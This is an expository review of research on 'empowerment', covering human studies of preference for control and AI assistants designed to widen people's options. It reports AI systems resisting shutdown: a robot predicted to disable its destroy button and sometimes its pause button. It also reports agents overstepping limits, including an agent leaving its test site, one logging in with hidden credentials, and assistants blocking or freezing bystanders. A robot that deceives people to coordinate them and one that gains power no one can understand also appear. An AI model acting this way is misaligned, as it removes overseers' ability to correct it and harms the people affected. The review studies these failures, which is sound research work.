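Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games where they could calculate empowerment directly. One was a small grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the direct calculation. When the same positions were described in varying words, direct counting went wrong because it treated each wording as a new state. Its typical error in the grid was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

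Agents that did better in these games also had higher effective empowerment. When agents weren't told to reason before acting, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Song and colleagues also compared effective empowerment with the true maximum. As the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the control available to them and earned less reward. The gap between effective and maximum empowerment can therefore measure skill.

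The results in more realistic settings are mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of websites modelled on popular kinds of site. Estimated empowerment rose with task reward on three of the sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but not on the shopping site, where the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had even weaker correlations with reward, at 0.16 or below.

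On τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, empowerment ranked three sizes of one model in the right order on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where all three failed almost every time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and each command produced its own error message. These messages counted as influence, as the useless switches on the board did.

### Noticing abilities that a benchmark misses

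A benchmark records whether an agent completed its task, so it can miss access the agent gains along the way. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one website and left the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The benchmark gives no reward for either. An operator could use jumps in this score to spot when an agent acquires new powers, without listing those powers in advance.

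One of the apparent failures supports this use. The model Qwen did badly at its tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit but had high estimated empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside websites such as the real Reddit. The score was misleading as a measure of competence but correct as a warning, since an operator would want to know that an agent had left its test environment.

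The method is better suited to reviewing many recorded runs than to stopping an agent on its first attempt. EELMA learned the effects of a successful login from runs in which the agent had logged in, and it has little basis for scoring an action that no run contains. It also misses influence an agent gains by changing what people believe or decide, unless the effects appear in text the agent later reads.

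## Whether people seek empowerment, and how their departures are measured

Psychologists can't make empowerment a person's reward, as researchers do with artificial agents, so they record what people choose and estimate how much empowerment influenced those choices. Under the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, people with no specific goal should act as if they wanted empowerment, so two of the main studies use games with no visible score.

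### Weighing one motive against another

Suppose a player can choose between options A and B. Option A opens up more further options, while option B involves something the player has used less often. The researcher gives each option one value for empowerment and another for *uncertainty*, which is higher for things the player has used less, and then takes the differences between A and B. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns these differences into a prediction:

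Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · ΔE + w · ΔU))

ΔE is A's advantage in empowerment, ΔU is its advantage in uncertainty (negative in this case), and v and w are the weights. A computer finds the weights that best fit people's choices. If both weights are zero, the player picks each option half the time. If v is 0.38, the player picks an option that is one unit better on empowerment, and equal on uncertainty, 59% of the time. If v is 5, the player picks it more than 99% of the time.

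The baseline player always takes the more empowering option, and so would put a very large weight on empowerment and none on any other motive. Real players depart from this baseline by giving weight to other motives and by making choices that none of the listed motives predicts.

A weight describes a pattern in people's choices, not their motive. A shopper who always buys the cheapest loaf will seem to like white bread if white bread is usually the cheapest and the researcher leaves out price. The results therefore depend heavily on which rival explanations the researcher includes.

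### Little Alchemy 2

Brändle and colleagues applied this method to three weeks of play in Little Alchemy 2, during which 29,493 people tried about 4.7 million combinations. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time. The game has 720 elements, but only about one in 75 possible pairs makes anything. An average player tried 158 combinations and ended up with 51 elements.

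The uncertainty value of an element is √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of combinations the player has tried so far and t is how many of them used that element. An element the player has never used has about three times the value of one they have used nine times. The value of a pair is the sum of the values of its two elements.

Each element's empowerment value is its count of later elements (83 for a human, 1 for an alien). Players don't know these numbers, but they can guess that humans do more things than aliens. To imitate such guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks on part of the game, using word meanings learned from Wikipedia. One network predicted whether a pair would work and the other predicted what it would make:

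Empowerment of a pair = P(it works) · Σ P(it makes i) · (number of elements i leads to)

For example, a pair that has a 50% chance of working, and is certain to make a human if it works, scores 0.5 × 83 = 41.5. A pair that is sure to make an alien scores 1.

The researchers compared each pair a player tried with a random pair the same player could have tried. The best model gave empowerment a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty a weight of 0.22. The method couldn't fully distinguish players who sought uncertainty from players who chose at random, so some of the 0.22 may be noise.

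Brändle and colleagues also tested *recency*, the tendency to reuse whatever one has just used, and found a weight of 1.76. The game encourages this because elements from a failed attempt stay in the play area. In an experimental version without a play area, the weight was still 0.68. People's largest measured departure from the baseline is this simple habit, but it does not explain away the result for empowerment, which had a weight of 0.40 when the model included recency.

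Other behaviour also suggested that players sought empowerment. They were more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after finding such elements, but less likely to keep playing after successes in general. Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to end on a success, soon after making something new.

Unlike channel capacity, the count of later elements doesn't depend on which elements a player already owns. The figure of 83 assumes that the player has every other element in the game, but a beginner who makes a human can use only a few of its recipes. Combining elements doesn't use them up, so the study can't show whether people avoid losing options, which is the concern of the penalties on side effects.

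### Empowerment or success

A pair that doesn't work makes nothing, so its empowerment is zero. Players who only wanted to make something new, regardless of what it led to, would avoid such pairs and so appear to seek empowerment.

To control for whether a pair worked, Brändle and colleagues compared each pair a player chose with a random pair that would have had the same outcome. With this change, the weight on empowerment fell from 0.38 to 0.08. At that weight, a player chooses an option with one unit more empowerment over the alternative 52% of the time.

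Part of the fall may have come from using the game's true recipes in this analysis instead of the networks' guesses. But in a second analysis, which kept a network's estimates and included expected success as an alternative motive, empowerment had a weight of only 0.12. With millions of choices, both results are far too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Most of what first looked like a desire for empowerment was therefore probably a desire to make something that works.

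### Games with meaningless names

Brändle and colleagues then ran two paid experiments with smaller versions of the game. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people combined familiar elements such as fire and lava. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people used the same underlying recipes, but the researchers had scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with invented words such as "Vode" and "Froint".

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
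|---|---|---|
| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements found | 89 | 28 |

The positive weight on empowerment disappeared when players could no longer use their knowledge of the world. This is good evidence that people look ahead when they can, rather than finding empowering elements by chance. But it doesn't show whether they seek empowerment or just successful combinations, because a player who has never heard of a Vode can't guess which elements are empowering or which pairs will work.

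The motive is harder to identify because participants earned money for each new element, which gave them a financial reason to make a human early on. Brändle and colleagues observe that paid players of Tiny Alchemy behaved much like the unpaid players online. Payment may have made little difference, or the unpaid players may already have treated each new element as a reward and valued empowering ones as a way to get more.

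### Children and infants

If the desire for empowerment is basic, children should have it too. Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did. The gap shrank with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the difference came from the children's strategy rather than from different ideas about what the elements could make.

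Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested children more directly. They showed three machines that turned one star into another to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot.

- The first machine always made a star of the same size, whichever slot the star went into.
- The second made a large, medium or small star to match the slot.
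- The third made a star of random size.

Yiu and colleagues call the first machine controllable, the second both controllable and variable, and the third variable. The second gives its user log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment over the size of the star. The other two give zero bits, because the first has only one possible result and the third's slots don't affect the result.

Participants then had to make particular things, such as hats of three sizes. Both age groups favoured the second machine, which suited the task. When the researchers asked which machine they would keep to make new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults still chose it, but only 31% of the children did, about the rate expected by chance.

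The question about play is a better test of whether children seek empowerment, because the child has no task. The result counts against the idea that they do so whenever they are free to do as they like. But each child answered only once, about machines they had mostly watched someone else operate. A surprising machine may also be more fun for a short time.

Evidence from infants is more favourable. In studies that Yiu and colleagues review, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds learned to kick, and in a later study they alternated between kicking and lying still. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move would have kept kicking. In similar experiments, babies kept turning their heads to switch on lights that they barely looked at, and they smiled when the effect depended on them but not when it happened on its own.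 Carolyn Rovee-Collier, who ran the ribbon studies, concluded that control itself had become the reward. But curiosity about causes could also explain the alternation, because kicking and then lying still is a good way to find out whether kicking matters.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Little Alchemy has no danger, no geography and only one kind of move. Lidayan and colleagues used Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools, find food and fight monsters. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over, who played for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons, but the players had no assigned goal and saw no score.

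The researchers also trained three kinds of artificial agent, none of which received a reward for empowerment. The first kind received a reward for discovering new territory, the second for visiting a wide variety of states, and the third for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. The researchers trained 13 copies of each kind for a million steps.

Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment as a channel capacity, whereas the Little Alchemy measure was a count of elements. For each state, they took the player's own record of what each action had led to and used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the capacity over one step. They then summed the capacities across all states and called this *experienced empowerment*. A player facing a tree who has found that one action yields wood and another does nothing has at least 1 bit in that state. A state in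 which the player has never tried anything contributes zero.

To keep the number of states manageable, Lidayan and colleagues described each one by what the player was facing and carrying, and whether the player's health or supplies had just improved. They also left out moves that only changed the player's position. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how the states are described.

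Players who experienced more empowerment tended to unlock more achievements, as did players who visited a wider variety of states. Information gain had no such relationship with success. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while experienced empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety might be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment the better guide later.

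The correlation with success does not show that players wanted empowerment. Unlocking an achievement in Crafter requires an action with a distinctive result, and such actions also tend to add to a player's experienced empowerment. The two measures would therefore rise together even in players who wanted only to make a pickaxe or stay alive. The steady rise in experienced empowerment is no better evidence, because a running total tends to grow for anyone who keeps trying things.

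The artificial agents, whose motives are known, confirm that scores are a poor guide to motives. Agents rewarded for achievements and agents rewarded for reaching new territory both accumulated more experienced empowerment than the children did. Agents trained to seek a variety of states did worse than the other trained agents even on variety. A researcher who tried to infer each agent's reward from its scores would have got several wrong, and there is no reason to expect such inferences to be more accurate for people.

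### Experiments on preference for choice

Psychologists have studied people's liking for control for much longer than they have studied empowerment. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, distinguish three sources of the feeling of control: having a choice, seeing results depend on one's actions, and succeeding often. Empowerment corresponds to the second. Success at an easy task can make people feel in control even when their actions have no effect, so an experiment on empowerment has to hold choice and success rate constant.

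Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, came close to doing so. They asked 24 students to imagine gambling in a casino with four slot machines. Two of the machines gave a green token 70% of the time, and the other two gave a blue token 70% of the time. All four gave a red token otherwise. In each round, a student chose a room with two machines and then played six times in it. Some rooms had two machines of the same kind, while others had one of each.

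Mistry and Liljeholm measured how much the machines in a room differed, and their measure equals channel capacity in this case. In a room with two identical machines, the player's choice makes no difference, so empowerment is zero. In a room with two different machines, you can tell which one the player chose from a green or blue token, but not from a red one. Red comes up 30% of the time with either machine, so empowerment is 0.7 bits.

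When both rooms paid the same on average, students clearly preferred the one with different machines. Another 24 students could also have a computer play for them, alternating between the two machines, which tested whether students just liked seeing more colours. The computer produced just as many colours, but the preference for the room with different machines disappeared when the computer was playing there. Students also cared more about playing for themselves when the machines differed, so they valued a choice more if it had consequences, as the definition of empowerment would suggest.

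Mistry and Liljeholm also argue that students gave up money for control. In some rounds, the room with identical machines paid $2.30 a play, against an average of $1.95 in the other room, and students showed no clear preference. But $1.95 is the average of one machine that paid $2.30 and another that paid $1.60. A student who always used the better machine would have given up nothing. (The money was imaginary in any case.)

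Control was also useful because the values of the tokens changed every few rounds, after students had entered a room. In a room with two different machines, they could switch to whichever now paid more, so even someone who cared only about money had a reason to prefer that room. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might weaken or disappear if values never changed. Their experiment is the closest of these to a test of empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, but it shows that people seek control when control is useful, as Kreps's diners do when unsure what they will want.

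### Choosing to choose

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, removed the practical benefit of having a choice. In each round, people could choose between two abstract pictures or take one the computer had selected. Each picture paid a reward with a fixed probability, which people had learned beforehand. The better of the two pictures paid exactly as often as the computer's, so choosing could not increase anyone's winnings.

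The 58 participants still opted to choose in 64% of rounds. The figure was 65% when every picture paid half the time, and 66% when one of the two pictures always paid and the other never did. In the latter case, they earned slightly less by choosing, because they occasionally picked the picture that never paid.

If money is the only result that counts, a choice between two pictures that each pay half the time provides zero bits of empowerment, while a choice between a certain reward and none provides 1 bit. The preference was about the same in both cases, so it fits empowerment only if the pictures themselves count as results, which gives 1 bit in each case.

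To measure how much reward people would give up, Munuera and colleagues raised the chance of reward from the computer's picture while keeping it at 75% for the better picture on the other side.

| How often the computer's picture paid | Rounds in which people chose to choose |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

The researchers estimate that, on average, people would be indifferent between having a choice and taking the computer's picture if that picture gave a reward 88% of the time, which would make a choice worth as much to them as a 17% increase in the chance of a reward. Even when the computer's picture gave a reward 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 people in this experiment sometimes turned it down.

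Participants differed in how they responded to risk. For most, the best model added a bonus to rewards they had obtained by choosing. For 28% of them, it also gave weight to the worst that could happen if they chose. These pessimists mostly liked having a choice when all the pictures gave rewards equally often, but avoided it when a wrong pick meant losing a guaranteed reward, even though they rarely picked wrongly. An empowerment maximiser would not avoid the choice for fear of making a mistake, because it never counts an extra option as a disadvantage.

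The last experiment reduced people's control directly. After a person picked a picture, the computer sometimes swapped it for the other one. This is the faulty light switch again, so the channel capacity is easy to calculate:

| How often the computer swapped the picture | Empowerment over the pictures | Rounds in which people chose to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 69% |
| 15% | 0.39 bits | 67% |
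| 30% | 0.12 bits | 64% |

Empowerment fell by 88%, while the preference for choice fell by about five percentage points, a change too small to rule out chance. People did notice the swaps. After taking the computer's picture in one round, they were less likely to go back to choosing when swaps were more frequent. Munuera and colleagues think people who kept choosing were trying to hold on to control.

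This result is hard to reconcile with empowerment as the main motive. It fits better with the first source of control that Ly and colleagues list, which is simply having a choice. In Mistry and Liljeholm's casino, people cared more about choosing when their choice had an effect, so they probably value both having a choice and having an effect, though only the second is empowerment.

### Language models in the same game

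In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five language models from 2024 or early 2025 play Little Alchemy 2. Before each attempt, the model received the rules, its current elements and a record of what it had already tried.

| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 25 |
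| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

Each model had 500 attempts. The figure for people also covers up to 500 attempts, but most players stopped long before that, so the comparison in the table favors the models. The models' training data may also have included some of the game's recipes.

Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight and relied on uncertainty instead. Making their output more random increased the weight on uncertainty but not on empowerment. Pan and colleagues report that o1 was the only model to give empowerment more weight than people do. DeepSeek-R1 still found twice as many elements as people did, so a player can apparently do well without giving empowerment more weight than people do.

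Pan and colleagues changed the method in a way that makes their weights harder to interpret. They raised an element's empowerment value after it was part of a successful new combination and lowered it after a failure. A model that only reused elements that had worked before would therefore appear to seek empowerment.

Pan and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features. Uncertainty was easiest to read in the model's second layer and empowerment in its 72nd, while the features that best predicted the model's choice were in the first. They conclude that the model decides before it has processed empowerment, and so thinks "too fast". But the early match between features and choices is weak evidence of an early decision, because a model that favours unused elements will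 show such a match in any layer that registers which elements it has used. Suppressing the feature most closely linked to empowerment weakened choices guided by empowerment, which suggests that the model makes some use of it.

Newer models are much better at this kind of game. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), players discover reaction recipes and plan how to use them on a limited budget. GPT-6 Astra matched the best human score in every trial, typically by its third game, while the best human reached that score in the first. The benchmark measures how well a model plays, not what it gives weight to. Much like Tiny Pixels, *Connect the Dots* (2026) uses an alchemy game with meaningless element names, but it gives the model a target element to make. A model that heads straight for its target is following instructions, so its route provides little evidence of what it would seek without an assigned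 target.

*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) studies how groups of simulated players should share discoveries in Little Alchemy 2. The players are designed to approximate human decisions. Such work relies on roughly correct estimates of what people seek, so it is worth settling whether players want empowerment or just new elements.

### Self-set goals

Players may also have goals of their own. Brändle and colleagues point out that someone who wants to make a solar cell will take a different route through Little Alchemy from someone who wants chicken soup. Both might make a human on the way, because so many recipes need one. If thousands of players each pursue their own goal, their combined choices will favour elements that serve many goals. This instrumental convergence could produce a positive weight on empowerment even if none of the players cares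 about having options.

The Crafter study offers some evidence that goals matter. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves and had a language model pick out statements of goals, such as "I need meat!" About 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'. Children who voiced goals more often tended to unlock more achievements, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Asking questions had no such relationship with success. The analysis covered only ten children, and the adults showed no similar pattern, so the result justifies studying goals further but is not yet enough to prefer them as the explanation.

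A better experiment would make the motives predict different choices. Suppose a player has said they want to make a solar cell and has two moves left. Their next move can make either of two elements. One leads only to a solar cell, while the other leads to a solar cell or any of 19 other things. The player knows all the recipes, and no other route leads to a solar cell in time.

| First move | New elements by the end | Can make the solar cell | Empowerment before the last move |
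|---|---|---|---|
| Element that leads to one thing | 2 | yes | 1 bit |
| Element that leads to 20 things | 2 | yes | 4.39 bits |

The bits include the possibility of trying a pair that makes nothing. Someone who wants as many elements as possible gets two either way, and someone who wants a solar cell gets it either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one element. Someone who wants empowerment should choose the second. The researcher could then charge a little for the second element to measure how much people value the extra options.

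Some players might pay because they could still change their minds about the solar cell. The researcher could test this by asking them to commit to their last move in advance. If they would still pay for the option to make 19 things they had agreed not to make, they would be valuing options for their own sake. If they stopped paying, they would have valued options for the reason Kreps described, which is that they did not yet know what they would want.

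## Whether raising another person's empowerment helps that person

An assistant is often unsure what someone wants, just as people are unsure what they will want later, so it might do well to keep the person's options open. A hotel porter who sees a guest struggling with two suitcases can hold the door without knowing where the guest is going. The usual alternative is to guess the goal and pursue it, as the porter would by loading the suitcases into a taxi. That saves the guest more effort if the guess is right, but causes trouble if it's wrong.

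### Helpers that widen another agent's choices

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried raising a player's empowerment in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft with its thrusters. An AI copilot shared the controls and earned a bonus for reaching states from which the craft could go many different ways. To compute the bonus, they simulated ten random flights from each state and measured the variance of the final positions. They expected the bonus to help the player because a stable craft is easier to control.

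Variance is quick to compute, but it can be a poor substitute for channel capacity. Gusts of wind that blow the craft around would raise the variance without giving the player more control. A craft that has landed can't go anywhere, so too large a bonus would give the copilot a reason to hover while the player tries to land.

Eight people played the same game in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024). Flying alone, they landed on target in 14% of attempts. A copilot cut crashes to 3.6% but reduced the players' autonomy. Without being told which assistant they were using, players preferred one that intervened more selectively and rated it higher for ease of use and control.

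Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one small grid, the leader's goal was an apple behind a door, which stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper had no information about the apple. If it looked far enough ahead and gave later steps enough weight, it stood on the switch, because the open door let the leader reach more places.

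Franzmeyer and colleagues then left the door open and moved the apple to the end of a dead-end corridor. A dead end offers few moves, so a helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A helper with a longer horizon stayed out of the way, but the researchers could choose that horizon because they knew where the apple was. A designer who doesn't know what a person wants can't check whether the horizon is long enough.

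In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for how much choice the leader had protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader's amount of choice changes at every step, whereas its reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. A measure of choice can therefore be easier to learn from than the goal itself, even when the designer knows the goal.

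### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved a link between a person's effective empowerment and the reward the person collects:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

The person's average reward, J, is at least (e/β) · √E. J is the person's total discounted reward, averaged over many possible reward functions. E is the person's effective empowerment, which is the information that their actions give about later states, added up over time with discounting. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. An assistant that quadruples E doubles the minimum average reward.

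The proof makes four assumptions:

- The possible reward functions are spread evenly, so no state is more likely to matter than any other.
- The person and the assistant could between them reach every state.
- The person chooses actions with higher value more often, according to a standard formula.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1, which means a long horizon.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. It makes every pattern of switches as likely to matter as any room, which excludes cases like the board of seven useless switches. The result is also only a minimum, which an assistant could raise while lowering the reward the person actually gets. Since J is an average over reward functions, the theorem guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

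Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's part. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
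| Uses Du and colleagues' variance | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another was nearly full. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following the other cook gave that cook's choice more effect. The scores are good evidence that the method works with a predictable partner, but real people might behave differently. The assistant also has to be able to see what the person is doing.

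### Writing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code that rests on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

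They started with finished programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text that followed, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The assistant learned to write the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold. In the simulations η was 0.32, which requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 80%. Suppose a program breaks off after "for i", and the author went on to write "in range(n".

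| Next token | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 99% | 99% |
| range | 95% | 94% |
| ( | 99% | 93% |
| n | 40% | 37% |

The assistant learns to write "in range(" and stop, so the programmer decides how many times the loop runs. The method needs no ratings from users. Another language model, Gemma 3, wrote the training programs as attempts at 4,138 competition problems.

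The connection with empowerment is fairly loose. The next token can't give more information about the later text than there was uncertainty about the token itself, so predictable tokens have little influence. Unpredictable tokens can also have little influence. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first tested their assistant on 554 programming problems, with Gemma 3 as the programmer. In each round, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens. The baselines were the untrained model, the same model with a limit of 10 or 20 tokens per suggestion, and models trained to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30. The programmer solved more problems with their assistant than with any baseline. When the assistant was Llama 3.1 8B,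 a small model from 2024, the programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best baseline.

A correct solution is less impressive if the programmer had to do most of the work. Ellis and colleagues also gave each correct program a score of 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). Incorrect programs scored zero. For example, a correct program would score 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200. The new assistant did best on this measure too.

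Eighteen people then took part in a user study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama trained with the new method, and the other was untrained Llama with a limit of 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to like both. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

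| | New method | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), but the preference is unlikely to be (p = 0.015). Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to the assistant stopping when it can't confidently predict what comes next. But people may just have liked fewer and shorter suggestions. The study would have tested their explanation better if it had included an assistant whose suggestions were equally few and short but stopped at arbitrary points.

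The threshold in the user study was also much looser. At η = 4, a continuation needs a probability of only about 6%, so the assistant would have learned to write the "n" in the example too. The study is therefore better evidence for restraint in general than for the strict rule of leaving every decision to the programmer. It also measured what people liked and kept, which doesn't show that they solved more of the problem.

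### Harm to bystanders

A programmer who accepts a suggestion takes no options from anyone else, but people in a home or hospital share the space, so giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, has said that patients won't regularly use a device unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built a set of grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to empower the user. Boxes trap the user in a corner. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest available path. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal, and one's success never prevents the other's. In some grids, they must pick up a key before reaching the goal. The assistant doesn't know their goals.

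In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box, which blocked a hallway the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or pulled the box back afterwards. It did neither, because the bystander's options didn't affect its reward. The bystander was also worse off when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it could move any box from a distance. In the fourth grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often.

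Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with four different measures of the user's options, including the variance used by Du and colleagues and the count of states used by Franzmeyer and colleagues. They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. The assistant harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

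The harm occurs only where there is a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time, and Yang and colleagues designed the grids to contain one. We therefore can't infer from the results how often an assistant would harm bystanders in an ordinary building. Still, the results show that the harm can occur even when what the user wants doesn't conflict with what the bystander wants.

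As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues ask whether such an assistant still does its job, but suggest that it may be better aligned with the interests of society. For future work, they propose combining empowerment with general human goals or social norms.

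In a simple sum, one person's gain can also outweigh another's large loss. If an assistant raises the user's empowerment from 2 bits to 5 and lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0, the total rises by 2 bits even though the bystander has no choices left.

### Adding up power without sacrificing anyone

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that penalises inequality. They first measure each person's individual power I from the goals the person could attain, and then combine the results:

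P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people affected, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. Here are four ways of dividing 6 bits between two people, with ξ at 1:

| First person | Second person | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2.00 |
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.68 |
| 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.91 |
| 0 bits | 6 bits | −0.02 |

Taking an option from one person can still be worthwhile if someone else gains enough. If one person loses one of 20 options, another person with 20 would have to gain two to make up for it, and a person with 40 would have to gain five. An assistant dividing money or other resources would usually split them equally, unless each extra unit increased a person's power by much more than the one before.

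Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version uses ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two things. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other's fall to zero. The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people start at 1 bit, one person's fall to zero is outweighed when the other two each rise above 2 bits. To prevent any gains for k others from outweighing one person's fall, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), or about 10 for a thousand others. With ξ that high, the result depends almost entirely on the people with the least power.

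Heitzig and Potham apply the same reasoning over time, so they would rather have two people take turns having 1 bit and 2 bits than have both at 1 bit first and both at 2 bits later. They also penalise uncertainty, so they prefer a certain 1 bit to an even chance of 0 or 2 bits. They chose both preferences deliberately. Their axioms narrow down the possible formulas but still permit some that favour inequality over time or favour risk.

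### How such an assistant would behave

Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and a person in a small grid with a locked door. The person wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the method can produce a whole sequence of helpful steps. But the grid had only one person in it, so the simulation couldn't test the rules for sharing power between people.

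Their other conclusions come from mathematical analysis of simple situations or from informal reasoning. One concerns a robot that must do A or B when a person tells it to. The person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. If a confirmation doesn't match the order, the process starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability to get the result they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that calculation doesn't account for human mistakes.

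Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. They expect it to tend to follow social norms for a similar reason.

Other predictions are less welcome. A robot that does research might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. A robot might also give people false beliefs about each other to help them coordinate, for example by telling each of two neighbours that the other has already agreed to share a well. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot expects. This is sensible, but the robot's honesty then comes from the added penalty rather than from the measure of power.

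Heitzig and Potham find that if the robot has a pause button and a button that would destroy it, it will usually disable only the second, because being destroyed would end its help permanently rather than interrupt it for a while. The robot may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press it often or considers its help very valuable. Nayebi's design for a correctable agent instead ranks keeping the off switch usable above everything except deference to people.

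### Paternalism

A robot that disables its destroy button overrides people's decision in order to protect their future abilities. This is paternalism, which an assistant was supposed to avoid by having no view about what people should want. In a more familiar example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

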